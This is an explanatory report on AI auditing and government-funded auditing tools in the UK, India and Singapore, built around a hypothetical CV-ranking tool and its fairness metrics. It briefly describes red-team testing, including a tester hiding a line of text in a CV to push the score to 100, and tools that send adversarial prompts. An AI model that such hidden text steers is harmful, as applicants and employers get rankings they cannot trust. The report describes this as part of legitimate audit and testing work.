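# Government-funded AI auditing tools and what an audit of a deployed AI system can establish

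## What an AI audit is and what the auditor gets to see

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated criterion and reports a finding. Some audits are required by law. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the European Union requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists five more laws, directives and bills of this kind. Companies also commission audits to win over customers, and journalists and academics carry out audits on their own initiative. Governments pay for tools, laboratories and schemes that are meant to show whether people can trust the AI systems already in use.

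A company can truthfully announce that its system "was audited" whether outsiders tested it for a month or a consultant spent an afternoon reading its policies. What a reader can infer from the announcement depends on what the auditor examined, the standard they applied, the evidence they had access to, and to some extent who paid for the audit.

In a hypothetical example, a software company (the provider) has built a tool that ranks job applicants. Employers (the deployers) use it to screen one million applications a year, half from men and half from women. The tool uses a model, meaning a trained neural network, to read each application and score it from 0 to 100. The system is the model together with everything around it: the application form, the filter that removes incomplete applications, the cut-off score of 60 that an application needs to reach a recruiter, and the recruiters.

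Suppose that 22% of the men and 18% of the women reach the cut-off. The difference, four percentage points, is the tool's demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions:

gap = | P(advance, given a man) − P(advance, given a woman) | = | 0.22 − 0.18 | = 0.04

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) defines it as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which is equivalent when every prediction is a yes or a no. If half a million men and half a million women apply, 110,000 of the men and 90,000 of the women advance.

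The gap is easy to compute, but readers can infer too much from it. It doesn't account for qualifications. If more of the men hold a licence that the job requires, a fair tool could show a gap, while a tool that advanced a fifth of each group by lottery would show none. The gap also doesn't show how large the difference is relative to each group's chances. A tool that advanced 6% of men and 2% of women would have the same four-point gap, but a man's chances would be three times a woman's instead of about 1.2 times. New York's rules require a ratio of selection rates, so the two tools would get very different results in an audit there. An auditor who reports "no material bias" has chosen a measure of this kind, and readers need to know which one.

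### Object, criterion, evidence, finding

Every audit has an object, a criterion, evidence and a finding. In the example, the object might be the hiring tool as one employer used it last year, and the criterion might be a company rule that the gap must not exceed two points. The evidence is the employer's records for the year. The finding is that the gap was four points, so the tool failed.

The criterion deserves the most suspicion, because almost anything can serve as one. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows an auditor to use statutes, published standards or policies that the audited organisation wrote for itself. A provider with a lax policy can therefore pass a properly conducted audit. Even a strict criterion needs a pass mark, and Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing,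 and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, found no generally agreed one. They ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%. The criterion also needs to be set before the auditor sees the results, because an auditor who chooses a measure afterwards can usually find one that the system passes.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) treats a test as one of several types of audit evidence, along with logs, monitoring output and development records. If a provider claims that its image classifier stays accurate on noisy pictures, the auditor can add the specified noise and measure the accuracy. The auditor still has to judge whether that result and the other evidence support the claim.

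Audit findings take many forms. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model. About 53% of the audits produced numbers, 34% produced a pass-or-fail or graded outcome, and some produced both. Only 19% produced an audit summary or report. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Because audits have so little common form, the American telecommunications agency NTIA argued in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that auditors have to disclose their scope and method if anyone is to understand or compare the results.

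In ordinary speech, people call several related activities audits. The broadest is evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, uses the word for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. Measuring how accurately the hiring model predicts later job performance is an evaluation. The result, 71%, becomes audit evidence once someone has set the accuracy the model must reach.

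In a red-team exercise, testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. If a tester hides a line of text in a CV and the score jumps to 100, that single result is enough to show that the weakness exists. But because red-teamers deliberately search for failures, their findings do not show how often those failures affect ordinary applicants. Finding no failures may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

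A certificate is a statement by a certifying body that a product, an organisation or a person met a named standard when examined. An audit often comes first, and it may examine how a company runs its affairs rather than a product, as with a management-system certificate.

The word "audit" gets most of its authority from financial auditing, and it makes AI auditing sound more established than it is. American accountants who audit public companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. They also want auditors to state how much confidence a finding deserves, on a scale of four levels. The lowest level involves a few weeks to a few months with one system and a limited amount of confidential information, and they regard it as the peak of current practice. Only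 at the highest level, which is not yet feasible, could auditors rule out deliberate deception by the company. Even in financial auditing, the public tends to take an audit for a guarantee against fraud, while auditors undertake less than that, a difference the profession calls an expectations gap.

### Four objects that come apart

An AI audit can examine the model, the whole system, the provider's processes, or the system's effects on people. A good finding on one of these doesn't rule out a bad finding on another. The hiring tool is an example of how this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

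Suppose an auditor examines only the model and finds that men and women both score 50 on average. The model passes a test of equal average scores. But the men's scores are more spread out. They follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 13 points, against 11 for the women, so a larger share of men score far above the average and far below it. With a cut-off of 60, about 22% of the men and 18% of the women pass. An auditor of the whole system would correctly report a gap of four percentage points, even though the auditor of the model correctly reported no gap in average scores. The employer can change the gap in pass rates by moving the cut-off, without changing the model. At 50, half of each group passes, and at 40, a larger share of women than men passes.

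The provider's processes might still be in excellent order. A reviewer could find a signed and dated bias test for every release, each carried out on average scores. An auditor who counts the tool's decisions will also not see how they affect people. If recruiters open only the first fifty names on the ranked list, an applicant in three-hundredth place gains nothing by reaching the cut-off.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a part as enough to judge the whole. In one of their examples, an auditor examines a company's flagship product but not a riskier internal version. In another, the company changes a filter, a prompt or a connected tool after the audit, so the finding no longer describes the configuration in use.

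Auditors are strongly tempted to test only the model, because it is the easiest part to test. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI were aimed at the model and 3% at the full system. One paper in their review was intended as an audit of melanoma-detection systems but covered only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier catches. According to the same review, aerospace auditors follow the rule that a requirement on the system must be tested on the system. The law does not always specify what an audit must cover. Cen and Alur note that New York's rules do not settle whether the bias audit covers only the hiring tool or the whole hiring decision.

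### Kinds of access

Auditors rarely see everything. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows terms from software testing to describe what they can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it handles an input). Grey-box access lies in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, data and the results of the provider's own tests. How much access an auditor needs is in dispute, but different kinds plainly suit different questions.

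| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it suits, for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to inputs of the auditor's choosing | Does the decision change if only the applicant's first name changes? |
| Probability scores | The number behind each decision | Did rejected women miss the cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin? |
| Internal activations | The model's intermediate computations | Does the model pick up an applicant's sex from indirect clues? |
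| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Were women scarce among the past hires in the data? |
| Documents | Design records, internal tests, minutes | Did the provider know of a gap, and what did it do? |
| Usage logs | Records of real applications and decisions | What share of women advanced last year? |

Black-box access lets the auditor run experiments on the system, such as submitting the same CV under two names or inventing a kind of applicant that has never applied. Cen and Alur value this access because the outputs come from the model in use. The training data, training procedure and network design are each compatible with many different models. Two training runs on the same CVs, for example, can produce models that differ in how they treat women. These materials can therefore give an auditor reason to suspect a problem in the finished model, but they are seldom enough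 to confirm it or rule it out.

Goyal and colleagues describe increasing levels of access to the model itself. At the first, the auditor sees only the output. The next level adds the raw score behind it, and further levels add the network's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output and working back. For a language model, the raw scores are the probabilities it assigns to words. In the hiring tool, an auditor needs the scores to tell a rejected applicant on 59 points from one on 12, or to work out what the gap would be at any other cut-off.

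Activations are useful for studying what the model computes on the way to an answer. The application form may not ask for an applicant's sex, but a career break or the name of a sports club can reveal it. To check whether the model picks up this information, an auditor can train a probe, a small separate model, to predict applicants' sex from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present inside the network. The auditor needs another experiment to find out whether it affects the score.

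Documents can provide evidence of a developer's intent and care, which querying the system cannot reveal. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like". The company's data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training objective earlier could at least have asked why reactions counted for so much.

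Usage logs record what happened to real people, while the other kinds of access mostly show what would happen. New York's rules allow auditors to use test data instead only when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. But logs can lack demographic information, and the same rules bar auditors from guessing an applicant's sex or race, so anyone who left those boxes blank is excluded from the corresponding analysis.

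### Who audits, and who pays

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation pays its own staff to examine it. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party examines the organisation, usually at its own expense, as when an employer inspects a hiring tool before signing a contract. A third-party auditor is neither the provider nor the deployer. Certification bodies and regulators are both third-party auditors, but regulators receive public funds, while certification bodies generally charge fees to the organisations they certify.

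The label "third-party" therefore does not specify who pays the auditor. Cen and Alur, by contrast, call an outside auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" only if it does not. Under their scheme, New York's independent bias auditors are external. Brundage and colleagues see a serious risk of rubber-stamping when companies hire their own auditors, because auditors who compete for a company's contracts have reason to please it. Insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend research rather than a particular model, because evidence is lacking on how the alternatives perform.

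The more independent auditors are of the provider, the less access they tend to have. A provider's own staff can see everything, but Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible and rarely learn their results. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists white-box access as available to first parties and possibly to second parties. Outsiders can get more access if the company cooperates. For example, the auditors who examined pymetrics' candidate-screening software had grey-box access, in an audit they carried out with the firm. A journalist investigating the imaginary hiring tool would be independent of the provider, but would probably have to apply for jobs under invented names to learn anything about it.

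## What governments have paid for, according to official records

Among the public programmes for testing and auditing AI, the British ones have the most detailed records, which consist of contract notices, budget tables and a policy paper with market figures. India names its projects and the institutions that run them but does not give the amounts, and the public description of Singapore's scheme does not include a budget. The table lists money that governments have announced or contracted for, which may differ from what they have spent.

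| Programme | Sum | Dates | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £500,000 | 2024 to March 2025 | Four teams | New ways to audit AI for bias |
| UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | Announced September 2025 | Applicants to an open call, as first announced | New assurance tools, mainly for highly capable AI |
| UK Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million before VAT | April 2026 to March 2030 | National Physical Laboratory | Testing methods, and support for firms that build testing tools |
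| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | April 2026 to March 2030 for the £240 million | The Institute itself, a government body | Research on advanced AI and tests of it |
| UK agent security and resilience testing | Part of a £100 million scheme | Opened August 2026 | British AI companies | Managing the risks of AI agents |
| India, first round | Not stated | Before December 2024 | Eight projects | Bias, privacy, auditing and related research |
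| India, second round | Not stated | Call December 2024, selection October 2025 | Five projects | Deepfake detection, bias, security testing |
| Singapore Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Not stated | Pilot February 2025, permanent since July 2025 | Not stated | Matching users of generative AI with testers |

### A plan for growing an industry

British policy is based on the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which is mostly a plan for growing an industry. Ministers wanted Britain to lead the world in selling AI assurance. The government counted 524 companies in the British market in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (what firms produce, less what they buy in). That is an average of about 24 assurance staff each, so the companies are mostly small. Third-party firms are only a small part of the market.

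These figures are uncertain. The same roadmap includes a second count of 161 assurance firms based in the UK, from the government's first study of the market in November 2024. The government did not reconcile the two numbers, and the size of the industry evidently depends a good deal on which firms are counted.

The forecast for 2035 changed even more. In late 2024, the government expected the market to grow six-fold by 2035, to more than £6.5 billion, according to FM magazine's *UK government announces AI assurance investment for businesses*. Ten months later, the forecast in the roadmap was £18.8 billion for the same year, provided that barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Starting from £1.01 billion, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year for eleven years to reach the earlier forecast, and by about 30% a year to reach the later one.

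The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. That was about 1% of what DSIT estimated the AI assurance market already produced in a year. The fund was for new ways to find and address risks from "high-capability AI systems", so a firm with a better way to test an ordinary CV-ranking tool might not have qualified.

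In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams' solutions are public.

The rest of the roadmap cost little. DSIT would convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics for assurance professionals, set out the skills they need, and list the information they require from the companies they examine. The consortium started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

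### Where the £11 million went

According to the roadmap, the fund's first round would open for applications in spring 2026. A UK government press release from the same day, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, contained the same promise.

On 21 January 2026 DSIT signed a four-year contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists the value as £10.5 million before VAT, or about £2.6 million a year, and £12.6 million including VAT.

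DSIT held no competition for the contract. In a transparency notice of 7 January, it justified this by saying that competition was absent "for technical reasons" and that there were no reasonable alternatives. It did not say what the technical reasons were, so a private testing company could not have worked out from the notice which capability it lacked. NPL is nonetheless a plausible choice, because it specialises in quantifying uncertainty and already tests how police facial recognition performs across demographic groups.

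DSIT's award notice, published about half an hour after the transparency notice, lists four tasks for the Centre: speeding up the creation of testing tools, researching good practice and performance measures (again with a focus on highly capable systems), helping companies develop and validate assurance products, and coordinating knowledge sharing. The tasks do not include examining particular AI systems already in use.

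The contract was probably paid for from the Innovation Fund, although DSIT doesn't mention the fund in its notices. NPL announced in January that the Centre was "a cornerstone" of the fund and would deliver on its objectives, and Crick (2026) also describes the Centre as part of the fund in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. If the contract came out of the fund's £11 million, £500,000 was left for other recipients. If the fund also had to cover the VAT, it was overspent by £1.6 million.

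No later official record indicates that the open call took place. *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the fund as active but mentions no call or awards. When OECD analysts last updated the entry on 28 July 2026, after spring had ended, they still wrote that the fund "will issue" its £11 million. The entry is weak evidence on its own, since it also dates the start of the fund to 2023, two years before the announcement. But the absence of other records also matters, because a grant competition needs publicity to work and a completed one would normally leave a list of winners.

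NPL opened a call for evidence in September 2026, which closed on 9 October. NPL asked respondents what they were unable to test, what prevented them and where public support would help, and planned to use the answers to decide which testing problems to take first. Crick points out that a prospective user who sees a test result on one dataset still has to ask under what conditions the test was run, how uncertain the result is and whether it applies to their own setting. Those are sensible problems for a measurement institute. The Centre was still choosing its problems six months into a four-year contract, so it would be unreasonable to expect finished tools from it yet.

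NPL scheduled the official launch for 10 November 2026. In the programme, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, it promised that guests would hear about "future funding and support opportunities". The most likely interpretation is that the Centre replaced the open round, and that outside firms will get any remaining money through NPL.

### After the change of government

Britain had a new government by the time the fund's first round was due to close. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by 20 July 2026, the date of a cabinet reshuffle that Woollacott (2026) mentions in *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*. Policy on AI adoption moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, who had welcomed the Centre in January, remained AI minister. On 24 July the government announced an AI Taskforce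 under Lord Vallance (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

The official website now labels the fund's original press release as a publication of the Starmer government. The label doesn't mean that anyone cancelled the fund, and the Centre's contract continues. But in its own announcements, the new government has allocated the money to other things.

A £100 million UK government procurement scheme pays for AI testing tools, among other technology. The government opened the scheme's first four competitions at the end of August, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). One, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology that helps organisations understand and manage the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The other three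 concern health service productivity, computing efficiency and defence. The government acts as an early customer, and the companies keep the intellectual property. The Treasury did not say how much of the £100 million each competition will receive.

The scheme belongs to Sovereign AI, the government's programme for backing British AI companies, which began before the change of government. When a peer asked in February 2026 what ministers were doing to support innovation in AI assurance, Baroness Lloyd of Effra cited the allocation of up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, according to Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026). Assurance is one of six focus areas in the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, along with others such as defence and health. That programme pays for equipment and other costs of creating an asset, but not for a company's routine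 operations. It could therefore help a firm build a test laboratory but not carry out audits year after year.

Far more money goes to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models. DSIT (2025), in its research and development plans, allotted the Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to maintain its current operations. That is about 23 times the Centre's yearly income from its contract. The new government then added £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This is half the £240 million planned for the four years after 2025/26, but the Treasury did not say which years the extra money covers. It was part of a Budget that included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms,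 as counted by Koopman (2026) in *Budget 2026*.

The Institute's budget should not count towards the money for audits of deployed systems. In its roadmap, the UK government contrasts the Institute's work on security risks from advanced AI with assurance across the whole chain of companies that build, adapt and use AI. Research on whether a frontier model can help with a cyberattack is of little use to an employer who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats women fairly. The £120 million is one of four security items in the October package that total £415 million. The other three are for biological threats and cyber defence.

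### India, Singapore, the European Union and the United States

India has paid for specific tools. PIB, the Indian government's press office, listed and briefly described the eight projects chosen in the first round. Civic Data Labs, a civil society group, is to build ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets citizens take part in auditing systems that make decisions about them. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a university, is working on Track-LLM, which is meant to fill gaps in existing tests of large language models by looking at how people use the models. A third project, at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT Delhi), produced the fairness tool Nishpaksh. Its brief was to develop a three-step certification process for "the Indian context": assess the risk of bias, choose the metrics, then test.

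The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes technical standards, is a partner in Track-LLM and in the fairness project. Its involvement could help get the tools into official use. But because the Centre helps both to set the criterion and to build the tools that measure against it, an outside check of the tools is more valuable.

The second round drew more than 400 proposals and produced five projects. The Ministry of Electronics & IT announced the results ten months after the call, in *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). The company Globals ITES and the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad are to build Anvil, a penetration-testing tool that uses authorised attacks to look for weaknesses in language models and other generative AI. Two other organisations are to measure gender bias in language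 models that advise on agriculture and release the benchmark as a digital public good. The other three projects detect deepfakes.

Of the thirteen projects in the two rounds, only five are about examining an AI system. Five more aim to build better models, such as by removing unwanted knowledge from a trained model or reducing bias in medical diagnosis, and the deepfake detectors examine recordings and signatures. The ministry ran all of these under the heading "Safe and trusted AI", so counting the whole programme as spending on audits would overstate that spending. Neither announcement gives a budget or a delivery date for any project, and both describe what the teams will do rather than what they have delivered.

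Singapore's government agency for digital media and communications (IMDA) works through the state-owned AI Verify Foundation. Their main scheme for deployed systems started as a pilot in February 2025 and became permanent that July. It introduces companies that use generative AI to specialist testers, and the pilot included 17 companies and 16 testers. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the application must be live or being prepared for launch, the test lasts up to three months, and a published case study or report follows. The entry doesn't give the scheme's cost or specify who pays the testers, which leaves their independence in doubt. Singapore grants no regulatory approval to participating applications.

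The European Union and its member states co-finance Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try AI products under realistic conditions in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and cities. These facilities mainly serve companies preparing to sell a product, rather than auditors with doubts about one already on sale. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology handles federal work on AI measurement and houses a centre for AI standards.

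### The economic case

Ministers in London and officials in Singapore give much the same reason for spending the money. They say businesses hesitate to buy AI they can't check, and that independent checks will lead them to buy more, which will help the economy. Narayan told Computer Weekly that people need to trust AI to benefit from it, and the Singapore scheme's declared aims include lowering barriers to adoption.

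The weak point in this argument is that the audit may not detect bias. Suppose that 100 hiring tools are on the market and 20 of them are seriously biased. If an auditor passes all 100, an employer still has a 20% chance of picking a biased tool. If the auditor passes the 80 sound tools and catches half of the biased ones, the chance falls to 10 in 90, or 11%. If the auditor catches 18 of the 20, it falls to 2 in 82, or about 2%. Employers might buy more tools in all three cases simply because the tools had been audited. A rise in adoption therefore would not show that the audits were any good, and a government that judges its programme by adoption could mistake a useless programme for a successful one.

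The British figures are also somewhat circular. The £18.8 billion forecast assumes that the barriers to AI adoption fall, and the government supports assurance partly to lower them. If assurance fails to do that, the forecast market that justified the support won't appear either.

A second argument is stronger and doesn't depend on a forecast. A good test method is close to what economists call a public good, because one firm's use of it leaves just as much for others, and once it is published, it is hard to charge anyone for using it. If a method for measuring bias cost £1 million to develop and saved each of 100 companies £50,000, the total benefit would be £5 million, but no single company would pay £1 million to save £50,000. In its roadmap, the UK government called market incentives to invest in new assurance methods weak, as this reasoning predicts.

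Buyers also have trouble telling good tools from bad. The roadmap cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If customers can't judge a tool's quality, careful firms find it hard to charge for the extra care. A public laboratory with no product to sell could help by checking the tools, and the Centre's brief to help companies validate their products suggests it could take on this role.

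The public-good argument fits ParakhAI, which is open source, and methods that NPL publishes. It fits the British agent-testing competition less well, because the winners keep the intellectual property and can charge for the results. One can defend the competition as industrial policy, or as the government buying something it needs, but those are different arguments. There are also few figures on the programmes' benefits. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money brings £8 of net benefits in the long run, but this is an average across all public research.

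### Tools without access

An auditor can do little with a free bias-testing toolkit if the provider refuses access. To find the four-point gap in the imaginary hiring tool, the auditor needs the employer's records or a way to query the system, and a grant to a software developer provides neither. Critics can therefore object that governments are funding only the easiest part of the problem to fund.

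Assurance firms told the British government that a lack of information about AI systems was a barrier to effective work, and the government largely accepts this. In its roadmap, it listed why companies hold back. They worry about commercial secrets, put delivery first, or don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some can't tell what an auditor needs and fear handing over too much. The government's response was to have the consortium map what information different kinds of audit require, as a basis for guidelines. It would "explore levers" for putting the guidelines into practice later, but the plan currently includes no penalty for a company that refuses an auditor.

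The AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments where an evaluator can test a model without the developer revealing its secrets. This removes the obstacle for companies that are willing to be audited but fear a leak. A clear list of what auditors need could do the same for companies that worry about sharing too much. Neither helps when a company refuses because it expects to fail. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse, so voluntary access will tend to produce audits of the better systems.

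Inspectors with legal powers of access would still need auditing tools. Even with every log and model weight, they would need a sound method for drawing conclusions from them. The objection makes more sense as a complaint about proportion. The British records list £10.5 million for measurement, while the only item on access is a mapping exercise.

### Evaluations of results

None of the official records described here evaluates whether a programme made audits more accurate or improved the audited systems. It is early to expect such an evaluation of the Centre for AI Measurement or the second Indian round. The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, and the UK government reports that the four teams' solutions are available, but not whether anyone has used them to find bias. Singapore comes closest, because every test in its sandbox must end in a published case study or report. However,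 those documents are about the applications, and even together they wouldn't show how many faults the testers missed.

The Centre's contract will not fill the gap by itself. The performance indicators in DSIT's notice require at least three research outputs a year, at least three collaborative projects or industry events, and a number of other external engagements. NPL reports on them every year, but it could meet these targets with mediocre work. A better indicator would be the share of planted faults that auditors find with the Centre's methods, compared with the share they find without them.

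## What the funded toolkits measure and how they fared in field trials

Four of the five toolkits in the table come from government bodies, and the fifth, Nishpaksh, comes from a government-funded team. Anyone can download and run them. What the user has to supply ranges from a saved copy of the model to a connection to the finished application.

| Toolkit | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
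|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify (Singapore) | Model file, test data, answers to an 85-item checklist | Error rates by group, influence of each input, accuracy on altered data | Report with no overall verdict |
| Moonshot (Singapore) | Connection to a language model or application | Scores on test questions, responses to hostile prompts | Scores for each risk |
| Inspect (UK) | Questions, a way of answering them, a scoring rule | Share of answers that satisfy the rule | Scores and a log of each run |
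| Dioptra (US) | Model, dataset, attack | Accuracy before and after the attack | Repeatable record of the experiment |
| Nishpaksh (India) | Survey answers, test data with true outcomes | Gaps between groups | Fairness score and a report for certification |

### AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022 and made it open source a year later. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists, for each checklist item, an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that the process exists. A company answers each item with yes, no or not applicable. For one item on openness towards customers, the process is to write an in-house communication policy, and the evidence is the policy document. A company that wrote the policy and then ignored it could truthfully answer yes.

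To run the technical tests, the user loads the model as a saved file, along with test data. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* calls this black-box testing, but the tester needs the file. A journalist with only a login to the imaginary hiring tool couldn't run these tests, and a provider that ran them would learn nothing about the recruiters who act on the scores.

The foundation lists eight fairness metrics, but only four are independent, because they come in pairs that add up to 100%. For example, the true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants the tool advances, and the false negative rate is the share it rejects. If the true positive rates for men and women differ by three points, so do their false negative rates.

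All eight metrics require the tester to know the right answer in each case. An employer can find out how the people it hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. None of the eight is the demographic parity gap. If 30% of the men and 30% of the women whom the hiring tool advanced proved unsuitable, a report on false discovery rates would show no gap, even though the tool advanced 22% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants.

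The robustness test alters the data and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. The software searches for changes to tabular data that flip the model's predictions, and it applies distortions such as blur to images.

The main explanation test, SHAP, divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose the average applicant scores 50 and one woman scores 54. Adding her experience first raises the score by 12 points, and adding her career break then lowers it by 8. In the opposite order, the break lowers the score by 4 and the experience raises it by 8. SHAP averages over the orders, so experience gets +10 and the break gets −6, which add up to her 4-point difference from the average. The calculation covers only the model's inputs. If the application form doesn't ask for an applicant's sex, SHAP can't attribute any of the score to sex, even if the career break is acting as a proxy for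 it.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a mock report on a model that predicts loan defaults. The imaginary company answered yes to 32 of the 85 process checks, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. The summary page lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. Accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data, and the report advises the company to consider making the model more robust. It does not comment on the 50% figure, which is no better than a coin toss would achieve on yes-or-no predictions.

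The explanation chart in AI Verify's mock report includes gender and race among its eight inputs. The advice beneath it covers how much of this to disclose to stakeholders, but not whether a lender may use race at all. For fairness, the company chooses the metric and decides whether the gap is acceptable. If it decides that it is, the report makes no further recommendation. The numbers are invented, but the mock report shows that AI Verify supplies evidence and leaves the company to decide what counts as acceptable. A reader who sees that a product "has an AI Verify report" therefore still doesn't know whether it did well.

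### Moonshot, Inspect and Dioptra

A company that rents its language model over the internet can't run a test that needs the model file. AI Verify originally supported only supervised-learning models, which learn from labelled examples (AI Verify Foundation, *AI Verify Primer*, 2023). In May 2024 the foundation released Project Moonshot for applications built on language models. The user selects the application, enters its access key and chooses a set of tests (AI Verify Foundation, *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*).

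Moonshot sends the application test questions, which the AI Verify Foundation calls exam questions, and adversarial prompts designed to make it break its rules. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of asking whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The tests follow a voluntary starter kit from IMDA, which in 2025 covered four risks: invented content, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA has since added bias in decisions. Testers are supposed to report confidence intervals and look at individual failures, so the method is more careful than a score alone would suggest.

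Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for writing such tests. An evaluator defines a task by combining a dataset of questions, a solver that produces an answer to each question, and a scorer that evaluates the answers. The dataset usually includes target answers for the scorer to compare against. The solver can be a single prompt or an agent that searches files and runs code over many steps, and the evaluator can change it while keeping the same questions and scorer. A model that fails with a single prompt may succeed with tools, so an Inspect score applies to a model together with a particular solver.

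Dioptra, from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a test bed for attacks on machine-learning models. To test whether altered images fool a classifier, a user chooses the model, the images and the attack, then compares accuracy with and without the attack. They can add a defence and run the experiment again. Dioptra records the versions and settings so that someone else can repeat the work. Evaluators who use Inspect or Dioptra still have to decide what result is acceptable.

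### Nishpaksh

Indian researchers have tried to go further by reducing fairness to one score. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a web dashboard for a fairness standard that the Telecommunication Engineering Centre published in 2023. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the standard applies only to tabular data and supervised learning. The standard could therefore cover a tool that ranks applicants from a table of their qualifications, but not a chatbot.

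The user begins with a questionnaire about seven areas, from training data to human oversight, and rates the risk of bias in each on a five-point scale. Next the user chooses fairness metrics and thresholds to suit the purpose, since a hospital may need different ones from an employer. In the last step, the dashboard compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes for each group and combines the gaps into a Bias Index and a Fairness Score:

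Bias Index = √( average over the metrics of (model's value − baseline's value)² )

Fairness Score = 1 − √( average over the sensitive attributes of Bias Index² )

The baseline is a second model that the researchers trained to be fair. The index measures how far a model is from that baseline, so it works only if the baseline is fair. Prakash and colleagues tried the tool on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, with a baseline and two deliberately biased models. The first five rows below are their published results, where zero means no gap. The last two follow from those results.

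| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model | Model with no gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in positive predictions | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 | 0 |
| Ratio of positive predictions, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 | 0 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 | 0 |
| Average difference in true and false positive rates | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 | 0 |
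| Sum of those two differences, ignoring sign | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 | 0 |
| Bias Index as defined | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| The same index measured from zero | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0 |

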